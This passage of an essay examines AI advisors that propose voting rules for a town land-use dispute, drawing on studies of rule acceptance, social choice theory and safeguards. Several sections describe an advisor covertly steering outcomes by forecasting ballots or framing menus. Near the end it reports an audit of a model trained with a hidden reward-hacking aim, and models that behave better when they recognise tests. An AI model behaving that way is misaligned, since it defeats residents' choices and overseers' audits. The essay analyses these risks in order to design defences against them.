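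An advisor that only proposes a rule avoids much of this. The residents can understand the Borda count even if they can't understand why the advisor chose it, and they can stop asking for advice without shutting anything down. Rost discusses a similar division in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS scores to inform a sentence but not to determine it. Rost thinks the division works because judges can still exercise their own judgment, and it is uncertain whether it would still work if the gap were much larger.

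The residents' right to refuse a proposal might not prevent this, because an advisor that can forecast ballots can also forecast which proposals they will accept. It can then look for a rule that they will adopt and that makes its favourite win. Their right to refuse would rule out bizarre or obviously biased proposals, but all five rules in the table might pass. The better the advisor understands the residents, the less this right constrains it, even though the decision is formally theirs.

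Yet steering like this doesn't require superhuman ability. Anyone with a forecast and a spreadsheet could have steered the 55 voters or detected the steering. A large gap in understanding matters more for procedures with many design choices, such as an assembly, where nobody can recount the result under another design. Rost's argument therefore has limited force against a single proposal for a simple voting rule, and more against a complicated design that residents must take on trust.

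The concern that an advisor can steer outcomes is strongest when people ask for its advice habitually. Rost describes how legislatures might hand over one field after another to an AI that had done well in the last one, each time by a proper vote. A town could come to rely on an AI's advice in the same way, asking first for a voting rule, then for a shortlist, then for the quotas and speakers of an assembly. Each request might be sensible by itself, but after some years nobody in the town might know how to design a vote. If the residents then refused the advisor's proposal, they would have no procedure to use instead.

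## How people respond to rules and processes that come from an AI

A town's residents partly decide whether it comes to depend on an AI in this way, and they may be less willing to accept a rule once they know that an AI proposed it. The players in the Democratic AI experiments voted without knowing which rules came from an AI. Other researchers have told people that a rule, a representative or a decision came from an AI, then measured whether they obeyed it, liked it or thought it fair.

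### Why losers accept decisions

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker staged mock disputes and varied how the court heard them. In some versions an investigator collected the evidence for both sides, and in others each side presented its own. Participants generally thought the process was fairer when the sides presented their own cases, even if they lost. Thibaut and Walker argued that this was because control over the evidence gives people some influence over the verdict.

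Having a say can make a decision seem fairer even when it comes too late to change the decision. In 1990 the psychologist Allan Lind and his colleagues let some students comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it. These students found the target fairer than students with no chance to comment did, though less fair than students who commented beforehand did.

Another psychologist, Tom Tyler, surveyed people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and the courts. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) he argued that people's view of an authority depends more on whether it treats them fairly than on whether they get what they want. He emphasises voice (a chance to state one's case), neutrality (applying the same rules to everyone) and respect.

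An AI advisor could do well at hearing people out and being impartial, since it can interview every resident and has nothing obvious to gain from the result. It may do less well at showing respect, because its courtesy may mean little to people if it is courteous to everyone. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments on trust, describes one by Bauer and Gill in which a human decision-maker could override an algorithm's score. The people affected saw an override as a genuine act of kindness, and they probably would not have seen the score itself that way.

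### Trust in a result that researchers had fixed

Fulay's experiment on losers' consent directly tested the effect of voice on 181 participants, all of whom saw decisions go against them. They voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants. Before voting, about half spoke to the AI interviewer for 45 minutes. About half, chosen separately, explored the display of other people's views and experiences, where they could hear recordings of those people talking about their lives.

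The display raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, which are large effects for a study of this kind. It raised willingness to abide by the decision by only 0.34, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Trusting a process may therefore differ somewhat from being willing to abide by its result.

The interview made people feel more heard, but it didn't significantly raise their trust. It also seemed to weaken the effect of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53) among people who had given an interview. The researchers suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and were more resentful when they lost. If a town has an AI interview every resident, the losers may feel heard but be no more willing to accept the result.

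The researchers staged the votes so that every participant lost. They chose which profiles each participant saw, so supporters of the higher minimum wage saw mostly opponents, and opponents saw mostly supporters. This is a reasonable way to study losing, but it means the display increased trust in a result that the researchers had fixed. In a follow-up interview, one participant who hadn't seen the display correctly complained that the system was "rigged". An advisor steering the stadium vote could use the same kind of display, and it would presumably work just as well.

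### Obeying a rule from ChatGPT

Fulay's participants only said how they would treat a decision, but Suri and colleagues measured what people did when following a rule cost them money. In December 2025 they showed each of 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second, and participants kept the coins left when they pressed a stop button. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus. That took 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

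Half the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half learned that another user of the same survey website had chosen it. Compliance was 64.3 per cent with ChatGPT's rule and 63.9 per cent with the person's. The study was large enough that a real difference of more than 6.7 percentage points is unlikely. Both groups expected about two-thirds of other people to obey and held similar views about how acceptable it was to break the rule.

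The researchers had predicted that people would obey a person more often, partly because people feel closer to other people than to machines. Participants did feel closer to a fellow user, with an average closeness of 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 3.9 for ChatGPT. The researchers then split each group at its midpoint into participants who felt closer to the rule's source and those who felt more distant.

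| | ChatGPT, close | ChatGPT, distant | Person, close | Person, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed in the task | 66.8% | 61.7% | 65.7% | 62.0% |
| Would obey if few others disapproved of breaking the rule | 50.8% | 37.0% | 50.2% | 38.4% |
| Would obey if nearly all others disapproved | 81.6% | 66.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% |

The differences in the top row could easily be due to chance. Closeness mattered more when participants said in advance what they would do if a given share of other people disapproved of breaking the rule. But the researchers didn't assign closeness at random. People who feel close to both strangers and chatbots may simply be more agreeable, so the table doesn't show that people would obey a friendlier chatbot more.

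### Why obedience isn't legitimacy

People obey rules for many reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that they regard ChatGPT as just as legitimate an author of rules as a person. About a third of participants said they would follow this rule no matter how few others minded if they broke it. Some may have obeyed because the rule appeared in a study run by researchers, regardless of who had supposedly chosen it.

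Earlier work by some of the same researchers makes this more likely. They found that participants complied about as much whether a rule came from the experimenter, a supporter of their own political party, or an opponent. If people obey an opponent as readily as an ally, their obedience probably doesn't reflect a judgment about who has the right to make rules. People can also disobey an authority they accept. A driver who speeds, for example, may fully accept that the government has the right to set speed limits.

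ChatGPT's part in making the rule was also small. The researchers wrote the rule, then asked ChatGPT 100 times whether it would impose it, and ChatGPT said yes 45 times. Of the 291 people they asked, 28 per cent said yes, yet most people obeyed the rule. In the terms used for the town, ChatGPT adopted a text that somebody else had drafted, which is the reverse of what an advisor would do.

The stakes were also low. A random draw determined which of four tasks paid a bonus, so if each was equally likely, obeying the rule cost participants about 30 cents on average. And the rule didn't create a losing side. The town needs the supporters of the nature reserve not to block the bulldozers or give up on local votes, and participants' willingness to wait 12 seconds is little evidence that the supporters won't do those things.

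Still, the result is evidence against the worry that people have a strong instinctive objection to taking instructions from a machine. Such an objection should have appeared here, where the rule was pointless and disobeying it was profitable.

### Being represented by an AI

Residents might react differently if an AI also helped run the process, for instance by arguing on their behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI policy. For the topic of privacy, these included personal ownership of data and limits on government surveillance. Each participant tried three processes in random order, each on a different topic, and later rated them side by side.

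| Process | What the participant did | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued her own case in a group with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Agent | Gave an interview to an AI agent, which then argued for her in the group | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the policy by itself | 6.1 |

Participants rated both direct discussion and having an agent as fairer than the single AI. They rated direct discussion slightly fairer than having an agent, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This fits the research on voice, because the process they rated least fair was also the one in which nobody argued for them.

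Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. Agents closed about 58 per cent of the satisfaction gap on side-by-side ratings, and about 40 per cent on ratings that participants gave during the process. People seem to have minded being absent more than the 68 per cent figure suggests.

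The word "direct" can also mislead, because participants in the direct discussion talked only to AI agents. When Anthis and colleagues asked how an agent would compare with a discussion among people, participants were evenly split. One found it hard to keep up with the bots, and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Participants whose agents were less cooperative liked being represented more, which suggests that people want an agent that pushes for them.

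### Influence that participants can't see

A separate experiment shows why such agents could be a problem. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people, and measured how closely the group's final budget matched what each simulated person wanted. Suppose a person wants to split the money between four priorities at 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the group settles on 25 per cent for each. The differences of 15, 5, 5 and 15 points add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a match of 80 out of 100.

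A simulated person got a closer match if her agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Stating exact figures helped too, and honest figures helped more than exaggerated ones. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least, while three other models were about equal. Whether agents argued from logic or from personal stories made no detectable difference.

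These factors have nothing to do with how many people want something or how good their reasons are. If the supporters of the bike park used a more influential model than the supporters of the reserve, the budget would favour the bike park. A resident in one discussion couldn't see this bias, because it appears only across thousands of discussions. She would be sincere in rating the process as fair, but she couldn't take the bias into account. People seem to sense the danger, since 80 per cent of the human participants were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

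Agents may also agree too readily. In an earlier set of 1,000 discussions, the agents wrote policy statements on governing groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents had already agreed. Anthis and colleagues switched the topic to budgets to get disagreement. Residents who have argued for years about a stadium might reasonably distrust a process in which their representatives settled the matter in one round.

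### Advising and deciding

People appear to distinguish an AI that advises from one that decides. In an older experiment, Starke and Lünich (*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*) asked 572 people about three ways to set the European Union's annual budget: politicians decide alone, an AI decides alone, or politicians choose among an AI's suggestions.

In Starke and Lünich's study, respondents tended to see a decision by the AI alone as illegitimate. They thought the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide, was the most democratic. But when they judged how well the process worked and how good its results would be, they rated politicians with AI suggestions no differently from politicians alone. Starke and Lünich had instead predicted that adding the AI would make the process seem worse.

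This result is moderately encouraging for a town whose council chooses among an AI's proposals. It also suggests that residents could find the process less democratic even if they think it worked just as well. However, the AI in this experiment suggested budgets, and people may feel differently about an AI that suggests the rules for making them.

When their own money is at stake, people may be more willing to let an algorithm decide. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) ran an experiment in which pairs of players earned money from three tasks and could choose whether a third person or an algorithm would redistribute it between them. More than 63 per cent chose the algorithm. Players preferred the algorithm about as often when a human decider had no way to favour anyone, so fear of human bias doesn't explain the preference.

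Once they saw the results, players rated the two kinds of decision as equally fair, but they were slightly less satisfied with the algorithm's. They reacted worst to divisions that fitted no recognisable principle. Suppose Ann earned 60 tokens and Ben earned 40. An even split treats them equally and a 60–40 split matches what each earned, but giving Ann 45 and Ben 55 is hard to justify on either ground. The simple algorithm made such divisions more often, which partly explains the lower satisfaction.

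The study predates ChatGPT, so the preference for algorithms may have changed since. The reaction to unprincipled results seems more likely to last. That reaction suggests that residents would more readily accept an AI's rule if they could say what it is for than if it were a long formula that gave surprising results for no obvious reason. With a Borda count, for example, they could say that it rewards broad support.

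### A new voting rule in Aarau

The Swiss city of Aarau offers some evidence of how people feel about an unfamiliar rule after using it in their own town, which laboratory studies can't show, though no AI was involved in designing Aarau's rule. In 2023 residents divided 50,000 francs among projects they had proposed. Each voter spread ten points over at least three of 33 projects, and the city counted the votes with the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to direct.

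*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that 17 projects won, compared with the 7 that would have won if the city had funded the most popular ones. The third and sixth most popular projects lost because they were expensive, and 12 cheaper ones took their place. Supporters of those two projects had an obvious reason to complain, since less popular projects won.

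Researchers surveyed residents before and after the vote. Afterwards, 26 per cent more people preferred the new method to the usual one, and 44 per cent more thought it fairer. According to Pournaras, people whose projects lost also accepted it. People who valued altruism and compromise were especially likely to come to accept it.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The 26 per cent increase is relative, so support could have risen from 50 to 63 per cent of residents or from only 20 to about 25. The first survey had 3,593 respondents and the second had 808, so people who disliked the vote may have dropped out. Pournaras took part in the research and argues strongly for such methods. With 17 winning projects, more voters than usual had reason to be pleased with the outcome, so some of the approval may have been for the results rather than the voting method.

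Even so, opinion seems to have moved in favour of a rule that academics had devised and most voters had probably never heard of. Residents' first reactions to an AI's proposal may therefore be a poor guide to what they will think after a vote or two. Reactions also depend on the kind of procedure proposed. Pournaras cites a 2025 survey of 1,876 people in Greece in which 80.6 per cent supported referendums, while 52.8 per cent opposed choosing members of parliament by lot. An AI advisor that recommended choosing them by lot there would meet resistance unrelated to its being an AI.

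### What the AI label changes

These studies seem to conflict. People obeyed ChatGPT as readily as they obeyed a person, preferred to have an algorithm divide their money, and objected to an AI that set the EU budget. Irlenbusch's survey helps explain this, since it finds neither a general aversion to AI nor a general preference for it. People's reactions depend on the task, the stakes, and whom they would otherwise have to rely on.

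In one field experiment in the survey, for example, telling job candidates that an AI would assess them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. The women may have expected human assessors to be biased. In another study, AI involvement in hiring lowered application rates, especially among women who disliked competition. Similarly, residents who think their council favours property developers may welcome an AI's voting rule, while residents who trust the council may wonder why it needed one.

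Learning that an AI made something can also change people's opinion of it. Listeners in one study valued AI-generated music as highly as human music until they learned where it came from, and then they liked it much less. In a study of artworks, buyers on average showed no preference between AI and human work, but some would pay extra for AI art and others strongly preferred human work. Similarly, a town could see little change in overall support for a rule proposed by an AI, even though a minority would never accept it.

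People also value control for its own sake. In experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel, participants were reluctant to hand decisions to either an AI or another person, even when the alternative demonstrably did better. Some resistance to rules from an AI may therefore be resistance to rules from any outsider. Irlenbusch cautions against treating such resistance as a mistake, because people may have principled reasons for it. People also rely on systems that don't deserve it, so acceptance doesn't prove good judgment.

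### The comparison the town would need

None of these experiments followed people through a lasting dispute. Participants lost only a vote on a website or a few dollars. The reserve's supporters would walk past the bike park every day, and they might lose the next vote under the same rule. People who accept one defeat because the process seemed fair may no longer accept the process after several defeats.

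None of the experiments included the most direct test, which would give people the same procedure for settling a real dispute and vary only whether an AI or humans had designed it. Suri and colleagues varied the label, but on a rule about coins. All of Fulay's participants read that an AI had generated the proposals, so there is no comparison group.

A test could use a dispute in which people have something to lose. The researchers would apply one rule, such as the Borda count, and tell some participants that an AI had recommended it, others that a consultant had, and others that a panel of residents had. They would ask the losers how they felt about the result, then ask again a year later. To keep the labels true, the researchers could first ask all three sources for a voting rule and use one that all of them recommended, much as Suri and colleagues collected real answers from ChatGPT and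 from people before attributing the coin rule to either.

Such a test should also vary what participants learn about the alternatives. Some losers would hear only who had recommended the rule, and others would also hear that their side would have won under a different one. If hearing about the different rule mattered much more than hearing who recommended this one, the town would have more reason to worry about what the proposal leaves out than about its "AI" label. Suri and colleagues suggest going further by letting people vote on a rule-setter or reject it, as the town's residents can.

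## Ways of adopting a proposed procedure, and what each one repairs

If the residents vote on the AI's proposal, the town gets the act of adoption that Rousseau demanded. Political theorists call this ratification, meaning that the people whom a procedure will bind accept it. But the vote needs its own rules, so somebody has to decide whether a bare majority is enough, whether the ballot may include alternatives to the AI's proposal, and how to count the votes if it does.

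### By which rule should the town choose a rule?

This is the regress Michelman described. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock stopped it by requiring unanimity, so that nobody is bound by a rule she refused. But unanimity also lets any one resident keep the town's existing rule in place. If that rule is plurality voting, the reserve's supporters have good reason to refuse a change.

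Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Social Mechanism Design*, think the regress matters less in practice, because people's opinions about rules are related to their opinions about rules for choosing rules, and so on. The regress also stops if people agree so widely at some level that every reasonable rule gives the same result there. If 90 of 100 residents rank the Borda count first, it hardly matters how the town counts their votes.

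The 55 voters whose ballots produce a different winner under each of the five rules have no such agreement if they already know what they want. Suppose the town puts the five rules on a ballot, and each resident ranks them by the land use they would produce. The reserve's 18 supporters put plurality first, since the reserve wins under it, and the Borda count second, since it gives them the playing fields. The other groups also rank the rules by outcome, so the ballots on rules match the ballots on land uses. A plurality vote then selects plurality, a runoff selects the runoff, and the other three rules also select themselves, so the vote only repeats the residents' dispute. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives a similar example with 19 voters and four rules.

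The result changes if residents compare the rules two at a time. With only two options, all five rules reduce to majority voting, so the residents choose whichever rule gives more of them a winner they prefer. Pairwise comparison beats the Borda count by 28 to 27, because 28 residents prefer the garden to the playing fields and 27 prefer the playing fields. It beats the other three rules by wider margins. A town that used the Borda count to choose between these two rules would therefore replace it with pairwise comparison.

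Countries usually choose electoral systems by this kind of two-way vote, according to *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025). In the United Kingdom's 2011 referendum, for example, 67.9 per cent voted to keep plurality voting rather than adopt successive elimination. An advisor that recommends the form of the ratification vote therefore has another way to influence the outcome. It can favour the reserve by proposing one plurality vote on all five rules, or the garden by proposing a series of head-to-head votes.

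### Rules that would choose themselves

Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, asked whether any rule always chooses itself. In his setup, people rank rules by what each would choose. A rule is self-selective if it chooses itself when a society uses it to decide between it and rival rules. It is universally self-selective if it does so whatever people prefer and whichever rivals they consider. People may be indifferent between rules that produce the same winner, and a rule passes if it chooses itself under at least one way of breaking those ties.

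*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* shows that the Borda count can fail to select itself with only five voters. Suppose three residents rank the reserve first, then the bike park, housing and the playing fields. The other two rank the bike park first, then housing, the playing fields and the reserve. The Borda count gives the bike park 12 points and the reserve 9, while plurality gives the reserve three votes to two. The three residents who rank the reserve first therefore prefer plurality, and if all five use the Borda count to choose between the two rules, plurality wins.

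Plurality can fail too. Suppose two residents put the reserve first and the other three each put a different use first, but all three prefer the bike park to the reserve. Plurality chooses the reserve. If the Borda count would choose the bike park, three of the five residents prefer the Borda count, so a plurality vote between the two rules would select the Borda count.

Koray considered rules that treat all options alike and choose an option whenever everyone ranks it first. He proved that the only universally self-selective ones are dictatorships, in which the same person's favourite always wins. A dictatorship selects itself because the dictator, given a choice of rules, will choose the one that lets them keep deciding.

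Koray and Slinko thought the test too strong, because it tests a rule against alternatives too absurd for any society to consider. When they excluded rules that can choose an option even when everyone prefers another, some non-dictatorial rules passed. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* reaches a different positive result by restricting which ballots are allowed. If some option always beats every other head to head, pairwise comparison is the only self-selective rule that treats all voters alike and meets Koray's two conditions.

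That supports pairwise comparison, but not strongly. A supporter of the Borda count can say that residents who rank rules only by their winners are voting about land rather than the rules. For their votes to be about the rules, residents must either not yet know the winners or be willing to judge a rule apart from its winner.

### Rules that would survive a vote

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) studied how people vote on a voting rule before they know what they will want. In their model, people choose between the status quo and a change, and a rule is the number of votes a change needs. A rule is self-stable if no other rule could get enough votes under it to replace it.

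Once people know what they want, a vote on how many votes to require usually achieves nothing. Suppose a new use for the site needs 67 of 100 votes, and 60 residents want the bike park. The 60 want to lower the requirement to 51, but that change also needs 67 votes. The other 40 will oppose it because it would let the bike park pass.

Earlier, when residents know only how likely they are to support changes, they can disagree about the rule for different reasons. Suppose six of ten people each support a proposed change 99 per cent of the time, and the other four each support it 1 per cent of the time. The six would most like a requirement of four votes, because if exactly four people support a change, they are almost certainly four of the six, and each of the six has nearly a two-thirds chance of being a supporter. With only three supporters, that chance falls to just under half. By similar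 reasoning, the other four would most like a requirement of eight.

Majority rule, which needs six votes here, isn't self-stable. The six can use it to lower the requirement to four, and the other four then have enough votes to raise it again. Only requirements of seven and eight votes are self-stable, since neither group can gather seven votes. Yet majority rule gives the group the greatest total satisfaction, and it is self-stable when everyone is equally likely to support change, even if that likelihood is very low.

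Some groups have no self-stable rule. Barbera and Jackson describe five voters, three of whom want decisions to require two votes, while one wants three and one wants four. If the requirement is two, the last two voters can raise it to three. The first three can then lower it back to two.

The remedy is to set a separate requirement for changing the rule. Majority rule that only a unanimous vote can change is always self-stable. No other requirement gives higher total satisfaction, so any change leaves at least one person no better off, and that person will vote against it. In California, by contrast, school bonds once needed two-thirds of the vote, but a bare majority could change that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55 per cent by passing Proposition 39 with 53.4 per cent of the vote.

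A town that adopts an AI's rule should decide separately how hard the rule will be to change. But Barbera and Jackson say they are explaining which rules last, not which are better. Requiring unanimity to change the rule would protect a Borda count whether it was chosen well or badly.

### Accepting a decision without agreeing on a rule

Dietrich (2005), in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, assumes that a group's own judgments about procedures should determine how it decides, rather than choosing a rule for everyone. He argues that voting on procedures doesn't achieve this, because the winning procedure may be one that most people think is wrong. People who can't agree on a procedure are also unlikely to agree on how to choose one, since there are more possible procedures than options and procedures are harder to compare.

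In one method, each person ranks the options and names the procedure she thinks is right, whether or not it helps her side. The group then chooses the option that most people's procedures would select. Suppose 14 of 30 people name plurality, 8 name the Borda count, and 8 name successive elimination. If one candidate wins under plurality and another wins under both other rules, the group chooses the second candidate, because 16 people named a procedure that selects that candidate. If the group had voted on procedures instead, it would have chosen plurality, and therefore the first candidate.

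This method gives no weight to the AI's opinion about the best rule, which answers part of the worry about steering. But with the 55 ballots, each of the five rules produces a different winner, so no two groups can combine, and the method becomes a plurality vote on rules. Dietrich also calls the method highly manipulable. If each resident names whichever rule makes her favourite win, the largest group, with 18 residents, names plurality, and the reserve wins.

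People may care who decides as well as what the result is. Dietrich considers a group of democrats ruled by a benevolent dictator who always does what the majority wants. They get the decisions their procedure would have produced but may still object. Residents could likewise object to an AI that, without holding a vote, announced what the majority would have chosen.

Abramowitz and Mattei allow for such differences. In their model, some people accept a decision because of its outcome, some because of the rule, some only if both are right, and some if either is. People also differ over whether the group must use their preferred rule or only reach the outcome that rule would have given. For each possible outcome, a program finds the rule that satisfies the most people among the rules that produce it. It then chooses the pair of outcome and rule that the most people accept.

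The largest number of residents the program can satisfy may still be very small. Suppose 100 residents vote on one proposal, and each accepts the decision only if the town uses one particular threshold out of the 50 possible ones from a majority to unanimity. In the worst case, the program can satisfy only two of them. If each resident instead cares only about whether the proposal passes, and accepts at least one of the two outcomes, the program can satisfy at least half.

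Abramowitz and Mattei also found a way to change a voting threshold without giving anyone grounds to complain. It works only if people accept results that their preferred rule would have produced, and if they always prefer thresholds closer to their ideal. Suppose a change now needs more than 60 of 100 votes, and somebody proposes raising this to more than 61. If the increase passes, the losers are people who wanted a threshold of 60 or lower, but the increase would have passed under their preferred threshold too. If it fails, the losers wanted a higher threshold, under which it would also have failed. A town can therefore raise the threshold one vote at a time. The method doesn't cover a choice between the Borda count and plurality, because they don't lie on a scale like this.

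The method could also help an advisor mislead people. It lets different residents accept the same decision for different reasons, and Abramowitz and Mattei warn that conflicting claims about what would have happened otherwise leave "room for deception". An AI that talks to residents privately could give each one the reason she is most likely to accept. A town that uses this method should publish all the reasons together.

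### Adopting the rule early

If residents adopt a rule before they know the options, they can't choose it to make a particular option win, and an advisor with a favourite can't easily do so either. Dietrich suggests asking people for their views on procedures once for a whole class of decisions, before any particular decision comes up, so that they have less reason to answer strategically.

This is a good answer to the objection that the advisor fits the rule to a forecast of the ballots. It is less effective against general leanings. The ten people in Barbera and Jackson's example knew nothing about the change they would vote on, but they knew their own habits well enough to want different rules. Similarly, an advisor that always favours compromise could still recommend the Borda count and help compromise options for years. This approach also comes too late for the stadium, although the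 town could adopt a rule now for later disputes.

### A menu with predicted winners

The town could instead ask the AI for several rules and the likely winner under each. The reserve's supporters would learn before the vote that they would win under plurality. This answers the objection to hidden influence, but it encourages everyone to back whichever rule favors their own option, which brings back the original dispute. If the AI forecasts that the playing fields will beat the garden by two points, the garden's supporters also learn that one or two dishonest ballots could change the result.

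A compromise is to explain the rules beforehand with examples unrelated to the stadium, and afterwards publish a recount under every rule on the menu. The recount would require residents to rank all the uses. Residents would learn how the rule affected the result too late to change this decision, but in time to reconsider the rule for the next one. They would also need the right to add rules to the menu, in case the advisor had left out every rule under which the garden wins.

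### Rules whose properties residents can check

Some properties of voting rules are easy to prove. If a resident moves the garden up one place on her Borda ballot, the garden gains a point, the use it overtakes loses a point, and no other score changes. So extra support can never make a winning garden lose.

Successive elimination doesn't have this property. Suppose 17 residents vote as follows:

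| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Reserve | Bike park | Housing |
| 5 | Housing | Reserve | Bike park |
| 4 | Bike park | Housing | Reserve |
| 2 | Bike park | Reserve | Housing |

Housing has the fewest first places, so it goes out and the reserve beats the bike park by 11 to 6. If the last two residents instead rank the reserve first, the bike park goes out, its four remaining ballots pass to housing, and housing beats the reserve by 9 to 8. The reserve then loses because two more residents ranked it first. A runoff with three options works the same way, so it has the same fault.

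Computers can check harder proofs step by step. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) did this for two proofs of Arrow's theorem, derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from them, and discussed gaps he found in the literature. If an AI proposes a rule with a proof that a computer has checked, the town doesn't have to trust the AI that the proof is correct, but somebody still has to check that the theorem means what the residents think it means.

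This device is particularly useful if the advisor is far more capable than the residents, because a proof is valid whatever the advisor's motives were. But the advisor can still choose among rules with equally good properties.

### Drawing a rule by lot

To prevent the advisor from making that choice, the town could agree on some tests for the rules and draw one at random from those that pass. If all five rules were in the draw, each land use would have a 20 per cent chance of winning on the 55 ballots. If the advisor persuaded the town to add a sixth rule under which its favourite also won, the favourite's chance would rise to 33 per cent. If the advisor could choose the rule, its favourite would be certain to win.

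Each option's chance then depends heavily on which test is used. One reasonable test is that a rule must never choose an option that loses every head-to-head contest. Plurality fails this test, so the reserve has no chance and the other four winners have a 25 per cent chance each. Another is that extra support must never make a winner lose. Using this test instead removes the runoff and successive elimination, so the reserve, the playing fields and the garden have a one-third chance each.

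Near-copies are a problem here too, since two slightly different versions of the Borda count would get two tickets. Some residents will also dislike a draw on principle, because they think there are good reasons to choose one rule and don't want the choice left to chance.

### Asking several advisors

A town that consults AI systems from several companies is less exposed to the leanings of any one developer. Suppose each of three advisors has a 20 per cent chance of leaning towards compromise. If their leanings are independent, the chance that all three lean that way is 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all learned the leaning from the same kind of text, that chance could be as high as 20 per cent. Because the advisors may share a leaning in this way, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were known to be independent.

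The town learns more when its advisors disagree. Du's models often gave different recommendations from identical ratings, and a town that saw this would know that the facts didn't determine the choice. It would then need a way to choose between the advisors, which would restart the regress.

A second advisor may be more useful as a critic than as another voter. The town could ask it for the best true argument against the first advisor's proposal. On the 55 ballots, a good critic of plurality would point out how many residents rank the winner last, which anyone could check. A critic that shared the first advisor's leanings might leave this out, so residents should also be able to publish their own objections.

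### Review by a citizens' assembly

An assembly could examine the AI's proposal before the whole town votes. Its members would have time to compare rules, question critics and send the draft back. This answers the objection that the residents only said yes or no to somebody else's text, and it means identifiable people can later explain what the rule was supposed to do. Dietrich also describes a version of his method that counts only a committee's judgments about procedures. An assembly would suit this version well because the members would have time to form those judgments.

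The assembly also needs a voting rule, but deliberation may produce enough agreement that the choice of rule does not matter. British Columbia's assembly was so close to unanimous that its recommendation would have passed under any ordinary threshold.

The people who set the quotas and invite the speakers can still influence the review. If the AI does this, it helps choose its own judges. Members who spend weeks questioning a persuasive AI might also come to share its opinions, so they should hear from its critics for just as long.

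### Expiry dates and repeal

The town could adopt the AI's rule for five years, keep the right to repeal it sooner, or both. Suppose that after five years 40 residents want to keep the rule, 40 want to replace it and 20 don't vote. Neither side has a majority, so the rule survives if its opponents have to repeal it and lapses if its supporters have to renew it. An expiry date therefore protects better than a right of repeal against a rule that persists only because nobody can agree on another.

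A renewal vote also helps against persuasion. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded after five to ten months. A renewal vote would let residents judge the rule after the original conversation's influence had faded and they had seen how people were treated under it.

But an expiry date can't undo a decision the town has already carried out, such as building flats on the site. The town also needs to decide in advance what happens if the rule lapses. If the town returns to plurality voting, the reserve's supporters gain from blocking any agreement. And a rule that is easy to repeal may change every time a different group gets a majority. Barbera and Jackson's separate amendment requirement is meant to prevent this. The town could set that requirement above a majority but well below unanimity, and use the expiry date to limit the harm from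 a mistake.

### Auditing the advisor for hidden aims

Researchers can also examine the advisor itself. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to get high scores from the scoring system used in training, including by exploiting its known errors. The three teams that could inspect the model's inner workings and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it.

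A town that uses a commercial chatbot is in much the same position as the fourth team. It would need the developer to give independent auditors more access, and would then have to trust the auditors.

Anthropic later gave similar tasks to AI agents, which found the planted aims in some attempts but missed them in many. Combining the results of many attempts helped. Researchers at several companies have also found that some models recognise tests and behave better during them, so a test that finds no problems is less reassuring.

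These exercises show that auditors can find some hidden aims, but not how often they would find an aim that nobody had planted, since the teams in the 2025 exercise knew there was something to look for. An advisor might also have only a slight preference for compromise, which is harder to recognise than a deliberate scheme. And its operator could change the advisor's instructions after the audit.

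### If the advisor can predict how people will respond

A very capable advisor might also forecast how residents will use these devices. Suppose it knows that people offered three rules tend to pick the one that looks moderate. It can then put its preferred rule between two that look extreme, and the residents will choose it freely. The table compares what such an advisor could do about each device with what it couldn't change.

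| Device | What the advisor could do | What it couldn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Early adoption | Recommend a rule that suits its favourites in the disputes it expects | Options that nobody foresaw |
| Menu with predicted winners | Arrange the menu so that residents pick its preferred rule | The recount of full rankings afterwards |
| Checkable properties | Pick the most useful of the rules that have them | Whether a proof is valid |
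| Draw by lot | Suggest tests that favour certain rules | The result of a fair draw |
| Several advisors | Make a proposal that the others are likely to support | True objections that a critic publishes |
| Assembly review | Frame the proposal to suit the members | Their power to reject it |
| Expiry and repeal | Choose a rule that residents are likely to renew | The date on which they must decide |
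| Audit | Behave well if it recognises the test | Training records that auditors already hold |

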